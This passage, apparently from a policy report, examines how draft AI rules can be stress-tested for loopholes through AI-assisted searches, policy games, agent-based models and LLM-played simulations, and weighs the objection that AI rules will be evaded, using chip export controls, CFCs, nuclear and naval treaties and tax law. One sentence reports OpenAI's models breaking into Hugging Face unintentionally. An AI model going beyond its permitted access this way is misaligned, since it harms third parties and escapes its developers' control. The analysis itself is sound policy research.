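A smaller study had more success with AI-assisted coding. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examined a section of American tax law on profits from selling a home. The section can be read in two ways, and in the paper's example a couple could exclude $500,000 from tax under one reading and $375,000 under the other. GPT-4o detected the conflict with only one of three ways of prompting it. The researchers then used AI models to help write both readings as a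 program, which detected the conflict every time. But they already knew about the two readings when they wrote the program, so the study shows that a program can reliably check a suspected conflict, but not that it can discover one.

Drafters of an AI law could use Fratrič and colleagues' comparison without writing any code. They could compare two corporate groups that train and sell the same model but divide the work differently among their subsidiaries. Both groups should have roughly the same duties, and if one has far fewer, the draft probably has a loophole.

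### Whether regulators or companies gain more

Regulators and the companies they regulate can both use AI models to find loopholes. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do, but this helps the public only if the regulator is the one using them. Optimists point out that officials can spend months testing a draft before releasing it, and that governments can pay for better models than most companies can. Pessimists reply that companies adopt new tools faster than governments, can act long before a legislature can respond, and need only one loophole that works.

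Testing a draft rule first would help, but a regulator with SocioHack's recall would still miss about four in ten loopholes. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of ten loopholes, its chance of finding all ten would be below 1%. Companies need only one that the regulator missed, although some of these would cost more to use than complying with the rule.

Companies may miss the same loopholes as the regulator. If both use the same model, most of the loopholes the companies find will be ones the regulator has already had a chance to close. A company with a newer model could find others. To judge how much protection an early search gives, a regulator needs to know how much two models' discoveries overlap, but no experiment described here measured this.

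The experiments can't settle the argument about speed, because SocioHack closes each loophole before the next round begins. Real companies have much longer to exploit one. Congress passed the drug-patent law in 1984 and didn't limit the automatic delays until 2003. An early search is therefore most useful for rules that are slow to amend. The experiments do weaken the argument that governments will have better models, because Qwen3-30B found most of the known loopholes and any company can download it. They don't measure how quickly each side adopts AI.

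Bad suggestions from AI models cause trouble for both companies and regulators. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) describes accountants having to talk clients out of false tax ideas that came from AI. But a company can sometimes profit from an idea that is merely plausible, while a regulator gains nothing from closing a loophole that wouldn't have worked. Under American tax law, for example, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy and has a reasonable basis for it may escape penalties even if a court later rejects it.

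Weak AI-written arguments can also do damage in large numbers, because officials have to read each one before they can reject it. The newsletter Import AI (2026), commenting on SocioHack, predicts an "institutional DDoS", in which automated systems exploit many government processes at once. (A DDoS attack floods a website with so many requests that it stops working.) None of these experiments included an agency or court with limited staff, so they don't test this prediction.

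Regulators could also make loopholes harder to find by using AI to write longer laws. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) predicts that AI will let legislators write provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases, and warns that powerful interests could use this to hide favours in the text. An agency that used AI to add an exception for each complaint about a draft would need to search the longer version again, including for loopholes inserted on purpose.

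## Policy games and simulations with players who respond

A red team searches a draft policy for ways around it, usually without anyone responding to its moves. In a policy game, people play the regulator, rival companies, foreign governments and users, and each move can change what the next player wants to do. Games can therefore show how actors would respond to the policy in each future scenario, which ordinary scenario tests leave out.

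### Adding moves to a scenario test

To test a policy this way, organisers play through each future separately:

1. Facilitators describe the future without the policy, including what each actor plans to do.
2. The regulator team announces the policy.
3. Developer teams decide in private how to respond, and write down their choice and their reasons.
4. Teams playing foreign governments and users see the developers' public moves and respond to them.
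5. Referees work out the results. The regulator may revise the policy, and play continues for another round or two.
6. The organisers score the policy on the situation after the last move.

Organisers should also run each future without a policy, because teams would do some of the same things anyway. They should use new players for each policy, since people who have just found a way around one draft will try it on the next.

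Suppose a legislature is choosing how to decide which AI models need a full safety test. It could use a compute limit, or it could give every model a short ability test and fully test those that do well. Each future contains 20 dangerous models, and the score is the number that get the full test. The figures are invented, and "chosen" marks the response that the developer teams preferred:

| Future | Developers' response | Compute limit | Ability test |
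|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Carry on as planned | 18 | 14 (chosen) |
| Steady progress | Redesign the model | 9 (chosen) | 12 |
| Steady progress | Release it only abroad | 11 | 8 |
| Fast progress | Carry on as planned | 16 | 13 |
| Fast progress | Redesign the model | 4 (chosen) | 11 (chosen) |
| Fast progress | Release it only abroad | 8 | 6 |

If developers carry on as planned, the compute limit catches more dangerous models than the short ability test in both futures (18 against 14 in the first, 16 against 13 in the second). But developers can escape the limit by training smaller models and recovering the lost ability through distillation, and then it catches only 9 and 4. The ability test is harder to escape, because a model has to do badly on the test and still be good enough to sell. It catches 14 and 11 after developers adapt, more than the limit in both futures.

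Teams don't always choose the response that is worst for the public. Releasing models only abroad would cut the ability test's scores to 8 and 6, but no team chose it because developers would lose their customers at home. An analyst who judged each policy by its worst row would therefore plan for a response that the teams avoided.

### Games that people have played about AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete over several turns to develop more powerful AI, and facilitators decide what happens. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from the first 30 games, when the designers were still changing the rules. Facilitators later looked back on 43 games over four years and found that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and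 that security against hacking mattered a great deal. They concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions rest on the impressions of people closely involved with the game, and its rules may have encouraged the races they saw.

RAND runs a series of games called "Day After AGI", about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The players form a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 games across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players per game.

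The conclusions are mostly about what the government should prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on games about AI and biological threats to propose better disease surveillance, more counterintelligence and monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. The format suits that aim, but it can't reveal strategic adaptation, because all the players sit on the same committee and nobody plays a developer reacting to the committee's decision.

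In CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), opposing teams played the United States, China and Taiwan during a global shortage of advanced chips. The scenario concerned disrupted supplies, not export controls. One finding was that Taiwan wants to remain the dominant chipmaker, so it may resist an American plan to bring production home, despite being a friendly government. Taiwan has since let its largest chipmaker, TSMC, build factories in Arizona while keeping the newest technology in Taiwan. This only weakly supports the finding, because Taiwan was already protecting its lead before the game.

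CNAS values games partly because players can fail safely, which encourages them to try unusual moves. Organisers then have to accept those moves. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, then sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A regulator loses the most useful result in the same way if it overrules the team playing a developer because "no company would do that".

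### Computer models of firms that learn

An *agent-based model* replaces the players with simple programs that follow stated rules, so a researcher can run the same game hundreds of times. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, used one to study machine-readable regulations. Such regulations let companies check whether they comply, but also show them exactly where the limit is.

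Each simulated market has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Over 240 periods, firms repeat strategies that have paid well and copy profitable rivals. The law initially limits a firm's risk score to 0.58. The simulation measures the share of firms between 0.535 and the limit, once by true risk and once by the noisier score that the regulator sees. The distinction matters because a less noisy score can make firms look more tightly clustered even if their true risk hasn't changed.

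| Rule | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear, with regular updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, with measures against gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 |

These shares are based on true risk. Clustering under the clear rule rose much more when measured by the regulator's score, from 28.1% to 40.3%, so a regulator watching only that score would have overestimated the change in conduct.

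Regular updates barely reduced the clustering, because firms learned where the new limit was. The measures against gaming made audits less predictable and triggered a review when a firm appeared to be causing harm, even if it was inside the limit. The reviews accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Removing them raised harm back to 0.197, while making audits predictable again raised it only to 0.179. Increasing the chance of an audit from 12% to 16%, with neither measure in place, left harm at 0.196.

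Some of this follows from the model's assumptions that firms save money by moving towards the limit and copy each other more when rules are clear. When a clear rule improved only the regulator's measurement, the share near the limit was 37.6%, hardly more than under the vague rule. With a wider band, the measures against gaming no longer reduced clustering. Xufeng He presents the results as a demonstration that these assumptions can produce gaming, not as an estimate of what real firms do.

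### Language models as players

The firms in an agent-based model can choose only from a list of moves. Language models can suggest moves that nobody listed, as SocioHack's did when they searched for loopholes. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a town with one company and three workers, all played by a language model. Other AI modules wrote laws, judged disputes and worked out the consequences of each move. The researchers told the company to maximise its profit and capital, and ran each version six times.

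When a new law closed one way of exploiting workers, the company moved to another that no law covered. In the version without laws, it also tried to break up strikes by offering bonuses to particular workers. In seven of its eight attempts to divide the workers, at most one kept protesting.

The workers' average welfare was 67.5 in runs where laws could develop and 58.8 in runs without laws. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only six runs of each kind and the results varied widely (standard deviations of 7 and 12). The company's persistence is also weak evidence about real employers, because the researchers had told it to pursue profit and gave it no reputation outside the town to protect.

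Another part of the study suggests that the models imitate textbook behaviour. The researchers asked 10,000 simulated people whether they would steal, commit assault or take part in the sex trade. Once the description made serious punishment likely, none of them chose the illegal option, although deterrence has never worked that well on real people. Results also varied widely between models. In one country with a real assault rate of 0.26%, a model from Alibaba gave 0.25% and one from Meta gave 12%.

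Buscemi and colleagues ran into the same problem with their game of AI users, developers and regulators. They had GPT-4o play all three roles, then Mistral Large. In one version, users could see whether regulators had a good reputation before deciding whether to trust AI. With GPT-4o, this led users to trust AI, regulators to be strict and developers to make safe products. With Mistral Large, users rarely trusted AI. A government's decision about whether to publish regulators' records could therefore depend on which model it consulted.

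In the version without reputations, the users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to trust AI, contrary to the mathematical prediction. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was combining the payoffs with information about public attitudes to AI from its training data. That could make a simulation more realistic, but a player's choices may then reflect those attitudes instead of the draft rule.

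### Comparing AI players with people

The most direct comparisons of human and model players come from security games. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 experts in 48 teams play out a crisis between the United States and China, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models weren't better substitutes for people.

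The simulated teams also hardly argued, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their actions. If such descriptions have as little effect on newer models, a game meant to compare a cautious developer with a reckless one would show both doing much the same thing.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students in four political simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. The fall partly reflects the design, since the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. But the models' explanations also emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little of the adversarial reasoning that a test for loopholes needs from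 its players.

Simpler games show that AI players can be better or worse than people at anticipating an opponent:

- **Rock-paper-scissors.** Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, compared several models with 411 people who had played the same 15 computer opponents. The strongest models won more often than the people because they were better at tracking an opponent's habits.
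- **Reacting to change.** Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models used the same rules of thumb as people but applied them more rigidly and responded less when the game changed.
- **Dividing resources.** In a Colonel Blotto game, players split a fixed budget among several contests, much as an agency divides inspectors among companies. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people beat the models, whose allocations clustered around a few obvious number patterns.

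These results don't give analysts a single correction to apply, because an AI player might find a workaround faster than a real company would, or might keep using an old plan after a rule has changed. The design of the game also adds uncertainty. In the markets simulated for *Artificial Institutions* (2026), the same AI traders with the same payoffs produced different results when the rules of exchange changed. Real traders respond to such rules too, but if a researcher simplifies the rules, the results may reflect that simplification.

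### Checking what games predict

The best test of games as forecasts comes from outside AI. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. People relying on their own judgement were right 28% of the time, and game theorists were right 37% of the time. When groups acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

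This is good evidence that role-play helps when each side's decision depends on the other's. But Green already knew how the conflicts had ended, and participants chose from a short list of outcomes, which a team looking for ways around an AI rule would not have. Nobody seems to have scored an AI policy game's predictions this way.

A game can show that a response is possible. If one developer team finds a workaround, and engineers and lawyers agree that it would work, the drafters have a reason to act even if no other team thought of it. Failing to find a workaround is much less informative. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is based on four games, and a workaround that half of all groups would find has about a 6% chance of never appearing in that many.

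More games would make such a miss less likely, but they wouldn't show how often real companies would use the workaround. Players don't lose their own money if a redesigned model sells badly, so they may take risks that a company's board would refuse. Paying them according to their company's results in the game would help a little. With AI players, thousands of runs mainly show more precisely how the underlying AI model tends to play. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* distinguishes between whether a behavior is possible and how prevalent it is. To measure prevalence in markets where AI agents trade, researchers would ideally have records of real transactions and know what would have happened without each new AI model.

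Drafters rarely have anything like that before a rule takes effect. They can instead add the workaround to the firm's options in a model of its best response, as with distillation in the compute-threshold example. Players in a game can find the workaround, but engineers have to estimate its cost.

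## The objection that AI rules will simply be evaded

Red teams, AI models and policy games all find ways around draft rules, and some critics conclude that many AI rules are hardly worth writing. The argument has four parts:

1. Anyone can copy a model's code and parameters at almost no cost, so a government can't recall a model once it has spread.
2. Researchers and computing power can move to countries without the rule.
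3. For the worst harms, such as an engineered disease, one actor that ignores the rule may be enough.
4. The people a rule is meant to stop will ignore it, so its costs fall on those who would have behaved well anyway.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make much of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue against drastic measures, such as requiring a government licence to release a model, but support requiring disclosure and audits. They call attempts to keep advanced AI from bad actors brittle, because such attempts rely on a single chokepoint. Building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, but in their view AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the controls. They would rather spend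 money on resilience, such as better computer security in hospitals and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, states more broadly that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes several layers of control, including compute thresholds and limits on access to finished models, so its version of the objection supports more rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause in AI development infeasible as well as undesirable, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

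The fourth part of the argument works better against rules on misuse than against rules on accidents. OpenAI didn't intend its models to break into Hugging Face in 2026. A safety duty that only law-abiding companies obey can still prevent accidents at those companies, which include the developers of the most capable models.

### Hirschman's futility argument

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) describes the standard arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. The *futility* argument holds that a reform will change nothing important, and the *perversity* argument holds that it will have the opposite of its intended effect. "AI rules will simply be evaded" is a futility argument, and supporters of regulation may be tempted to dismiss it as a stock objection to reform.

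Labeling the argument doesn't refute it. Hirschman studied why such claims appeal to people, and a claim can be old and convenient and still be correct. He accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, and pointed out that progressives make the same arguments when their opponents are in power. In a later essay for The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take the objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers.

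Hirschman's essay is more useful for its warning about lists of possible evasions. Some American reformers wanted to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages. A memorandum listed everything the fathers might do in response, such as working off the books or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought the exercise worthwhile but noted that imagining a response shows very little about how many people will choose it. A red team's list of loopholes likewise shows very little about how many regulated actors will use them.

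He also thought that side effects usually reduce a reform's benefit without eliminating it. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths. One of his reasons was that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice when something backfires and correct it. This is less reassuring for AI, because a government setting its first compute threshold has no earlier version to learn from, and it can't correct its policy in time if the first failure is a catastrophe.

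### Four different claims

People who say that a rule "will be evaded" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Some actors will evade the rule | One well-documented case |
| Most actors will evade it | The number of evaders, and the number of actors who want to do what the rule forbids |
| The rule has no net effect | The total amount of the activity under the rule, wherever it takes place, and an estimate of the total without the rule |
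| The rule makes things worse | Both totals, and evidence that the remaining activity does more harm or that the rule set off something harmful |

The second claim doesn't imply the third. Suppose ten companies each plan to use the same amount of computing power to train a kind of model that a new law bans. Four obey, and the other six train one secretly but use only half the computing power they had planned, to avoid attention. Most of the companies have evaded the law, yet it has prevented 70% of the planned computing.

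The third claim can also be true when the second is false. If 99 of 100 image generators obey a ban on fake nudes and all their users move to the hundredth, almost every company has complied and the ban has achieved nothing. Age checks on adult websites partly followed this pattern, since total viewing on the main sites fell by only about 10%.

### What detected cases can show

A rule's *effectiveness* is the share of the counterfactual activity that it prevented. If C is the amount of the activity without the rule and A is the amount that still takes place, by whatever route, then

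effectiveness = (C − A)/C.

Inspectors and journalists see only D, the number of breaches they detect, and not C or A. If they detect a fraction d of all breaches, the true number is D/d. If breaches are also the only remaining activity, effectiveness is 1 − D/(d·C).

Suppose inspectors catch 50 breaches. If they catch half of all breaches, there were 100, and if they catch one in ten, there were 500. The rule's effectiveness then depends on how many there would have been without it:

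| Counterfactual number | Inspectors catch half | Inspectors catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 83% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 90% |

The same 50 cases are compatible with a rule that barely works and with one that works almost perfectly.

News coverage can make a rule look better than it is because successful evaders don't appear in it. It can also make the rule look worse, since it leaves out companies that read the law and dropped their plans. A rise in detected cases may mean more evasion or only more inspectors.

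Comparing records kept by different people can reveal breaches that no inspector has found. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) used trade statistics to look for smuggled AI chips. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Part of the gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include unrestricted servers. But the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. This improves the estimate of A, but it can't show how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

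### Whether chip controls work

The effectiveness of export controls on AI chips depends on how much computing power China would have had without them. Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025 is often taken to mean that the controls failed, but it only describes where the chips came from. On Epoch AI's figures, with a rough allowance for rented chips, Chinese companies could use about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at that time, or a tenth of the world's total. If they would have had a fifth without the controls, the controls reduced their computing power by about half; if they would have had 12%, the reduction was only about a sixth.

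Prices give another rough estimate of how much the controls reduce Chinese companies' computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs these companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. If they spend the same amount either way, they get 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the computing power they would otherwise have, a reduction of about 38%. If the higher price also leads them to cut their budgets, the reduction is larger.

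Both calculations are only as reliable as their assumptions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a credible count of China's compute, any judgement of the controls is guesswork.

Statements by Chinese companies support the view that the controls still constrain them. After the United States restricted the use of foreign data centres in November 2026, Tencent's president told investors that the change "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). Executives may welcome an excuse for delays, but they rarely give shareholders bad news without a reason. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

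That rule may become easier to assess than the earlier ones, because the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a forecast before the rule was announced. It projected that the computing power available to Chinese companies in foreign data centres would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the total reached only 1.4 million, the rule would appear to have prevented half of the rental. If the companies had made up 0.7 million of the shortfall with smuggled or Chinese chips, the rule's net effectiveness would be 25%. However, the projection could have been wrong even without the rule.

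Critics reply that the controls are creating a stronger competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese rivals have since become "giants" (ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls boost local chipmakers* (2026)). Huang has billions of dollars of sales at stake, but Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and does not sell chips, makes a similar argument. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he says that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps Beijing reach the self-sufficiency it wants, and cites a $47 billion state fund for chipmaking launched in 2024. But China set up the first of these funds in 2014, long before the controls.

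Hirschman noticed that it is hard to argue both futility and perversity, and the debate over chip export controls shows why. If smugglers and foreign data centres supplied all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted, Huawei would gain few customers from the controls. The controls can strengthen Huawei only to the extent that they limit Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips. Both criticisms could still be right at different times, if the controls reduce China's computing power now and lead to an independent Chinese industry that makes them useless later.

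How soon that could happen depends on production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output and still put it at 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Kok and colleagues. Extra customers don't immediately increase the output of a manufacturer that already sells everything it can make, though they give it money and a reason to expand.

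Export controls can have a real effect even when companies evade them heavily. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that can carry silicon wafers between them. One was on an American blacklist, while the other could import advanced equipment because it officially made older types of chip. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese companies could set up new firms faster than American officials could list them, but still judged that the controls had slowed China. They estimated the gap in advanced processors at about five years.

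A control can also reduce computing power without reducing AI models' capabilities nearly as much. Chatham House accepts that the controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings article suggesting that the shortage may even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. Establishing that would require showing that the extra efficiency contributed more to progress than the missing chips would have. Engineers with plenty of chips could use most of the same methods.

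### Rules that held in part

#### Taxes

Tax authorities have the best evidence on evasion because they audit people at random, which lets them estimate how common it is. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that for 2014 to 2016, Americans failed to report about 1% of income when the payer both withheld tax and reported the payment. For income that others rarely reported, such as the earnings of many small businesses, the figure was 55%. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues also found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had reported, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves. Honesty alone doesn't explain the difference, since many people have both kinds of income.

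Chipmakers and cloud companies could report on AI developers much as employers report their staff's pay to tax authorities, because they know how much computing power each customer buys. Developers that train in their own data centres would largely report on themselves, as self-employed workers do. American chip controls currently lack such a check after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls rely on officials to verify who is using a chip and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

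#### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to end nearly all production by 1996, while poorer ones had until 2010, so smugglers could buy CFCs lawfully in one country and sell them in another. This illegal trade thrived, with high estimates of just under 40,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, but that was less than 4% of the about one million tonnes the world had used each year before the treaty.

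Scientists could check total emissions by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

AI chips, like CFCs, come from a few large manufacturers. But no instrument can measure the world's total of secret training runs from outside, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which made the CFC ban much cheaper to obey. The harm from CFCs was also different, because each tonne does a little damage, so a treaty that stops 96% of them prevents nearly all the damage.

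#### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, expecting many new nuclear states, worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Six countries probably had the bomb by then, counting Israel, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired and kept it since. If 25 countries would otherwise have had it, efforts to stop the spread prevented 16 of 19 additions, or 84%. If only ten would have, those efforts prevented one of four. Many governments may never have wanted a bomb, and American security guarantees discouraged others, so the treaty was not the only reason so few countries acquired one.

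Large AI data centres, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, need a great deal of power and are hard to hide from satellites. But a trained model can be used without repeating the work that produced it. When the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment designs to several countries, the buyers still had to build the plants. Someone who steals a trained model avoids training, the most expensive step, and needs far less computing power to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

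#### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. Navies soon built cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, an early case of bunching. A 1930 treaty exempted ships of up to 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that size and loaded them with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934. Under a separate agreement with Britain, Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, though it displaced nearly 42,000.

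Even so, the signatories scrapped dozens of battleships and mostly stopped building new ones for more than a decade. Cheating on size was easier than cheating on numbers, since spies could count the ships in a harbour but couldn't weigh them. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because outsiders can count large data centres but can't see how much computation goes into a particular model. Avoidance and cheating had weakened the naval treaty, but its limits ended at the close of 1936 because Japan had given lawful notice that it was leaving.

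#### Encryption

Critics prefer to cite the American controls on encryption software in the 1990s as a precedent. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of a restricted program, and the government eventually dropped most of the restrictions. Mueller argues that the internet became safer and American companies stronger as a result. Encryption software ran on any ordinary computer and needed no scarce hardware, so there was little for the government to control. Much the same is true of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a training run on thousands of advanced chips depends on scarce hardware, which gives the government more to control.

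### When the objection succeeds

The strength of the objection depends first on how much harm one evader can do. Suppose a rule stops 95% of the actors who would otherwise do something dangerous. If each actor would do a similar amount of damage, as with sellers of CFCs, the rule prevents 95% of the harm. But if a single actor can cause a catastrophe, and 50 actors each have an independent 5% chance of getting around the rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. With only five such actors, it is 23%. A rule against such a danger therefore has to both deter most capable actors and keep their number small.

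Evasion may also take time, and even a temporary delay can be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can provide a delay of at most a few months, which governments should use to strengthen defences. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix software flaws that a new model can find. If they start at once and criminals get an equally good model after three months, the hospitals are exposed for three months instead of six. If they start only when the criminals get the model, they are still exposed for six months.

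A three-month delay would help the hospitals in this example, but other problems would need a much longer one. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, much longer than the American lead over China, and so wants an international agreement to slow development.

Rules are also harder to evade when the regulated input is concentrated. A few companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, so officials have few suppliers to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes concentrating the chips in fewer countries and data centres, so that fewer parties would have to join an agreement. Better training methods make evasion easier. If a developer can build a dangerous model with a few hundred chips, many more actors can do it, and each is harder to find.

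A government can respond to evasion by controlling more things, but this imposes a growing burden. American rules first covered the speed of chips and now cover who may rent time in a Malaysian data centre. Mueller argues that controlling compute chokepoints can't work without extending control to more and more of the digital economy. Even a rule that is hard to evade may not justify that burden.

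The objection is weakest against rules on large training runs, because the runs need scarce chips and conspicuous buildings, and because even a delay gives everyone else time to prepare. It is strongest against a ban on an open-weight model that thousands of people already have, if one of them could use it to start an epidemic. No supplier controls the input any longer and the time to prepare has passed, so a government that wanted to restrict the model had to act before its release. After release, only resilience measures remain, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, which works against anyone who needs to place one, whichever model they used.

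## Changing a rule after a test finds a way around it

Legislators who learn of a loophole before they vote can make the wording more precise, add a broad clause against avoidance, or give an agency power to act later. Companies will adapt to the repaired rule too, so each repair needs the same test as the original draft.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do. A *standard*, such as a ban on driving too fast, leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards what the law required. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right limit first, and that standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later assesses their actions.

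Whether a rule or a standard is better therefore depends partly on how many cases the law will cover. Suppose that a rule costs $20 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each case. The rule is cheaper above 200 cases. On these invented figures, a standard would be cheaper for the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and a rule would be cheaper for hiring software used by thousands of employers.

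Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer told to take "reasonable care" doesn't know how many months of testing would be enough, so an honest developer may test too much and a careless one too little.

A company that wants to avoid a rule can keep its model just under a limit of 10^26 operations, whereas a standard such as "models at the frontier" gives it no exact threshold to stay below. But companies can exploit standards too. A regulator deciding whether a precaution was reasonable has to ask what it would have cost, and the company knows that best and has a reason to exaggerate.

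Kaplow separated this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A law with fifty exceptions is still a rule if the legislature settles all fifty before anyone acts. So if drafters respond to a red team's findings only by adding detail, companies can still plan around the law, though doing so may cost more.

### General anti-avoidance clauses

Many tax laws back up precise rules with a more general standard. A *general anti-avoidance rule* lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. Britain's version, adopted in 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Tax officials must consult an independent panel before using it. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme in which a company had rewarded people with gold bullion to avoid tax.

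A Canadian case shows the strength of such a clause and its main drawback, which is delay. A company in Canada can lose the use of old tax losses when someone acquires control of it, which normally means a majority of the votes. In 2008 an investor took a large financial stake in Deans Knight, a company with about C$90 million in losses and other deductions, but arranged to hold rights to only 35% of the votes. The Supreme Court applied the general clause and refused the deductions in 2023, 15 years after the deal, by which time an AI developer would have replaced its models many times.

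There is little evidence on how much these clauses deter tax avoidance. Sidney Leung, Grant Richardson and Grantley Taylor reported in 2019 that listed Chinese companies avoided less tax after China adopted a general clause in 2008. But the same reform cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which also made avoidance less worthwhile, so the clause may explain only part of the drop. Counting court cases doesn't help much, since a clause that deters people produces few cases.

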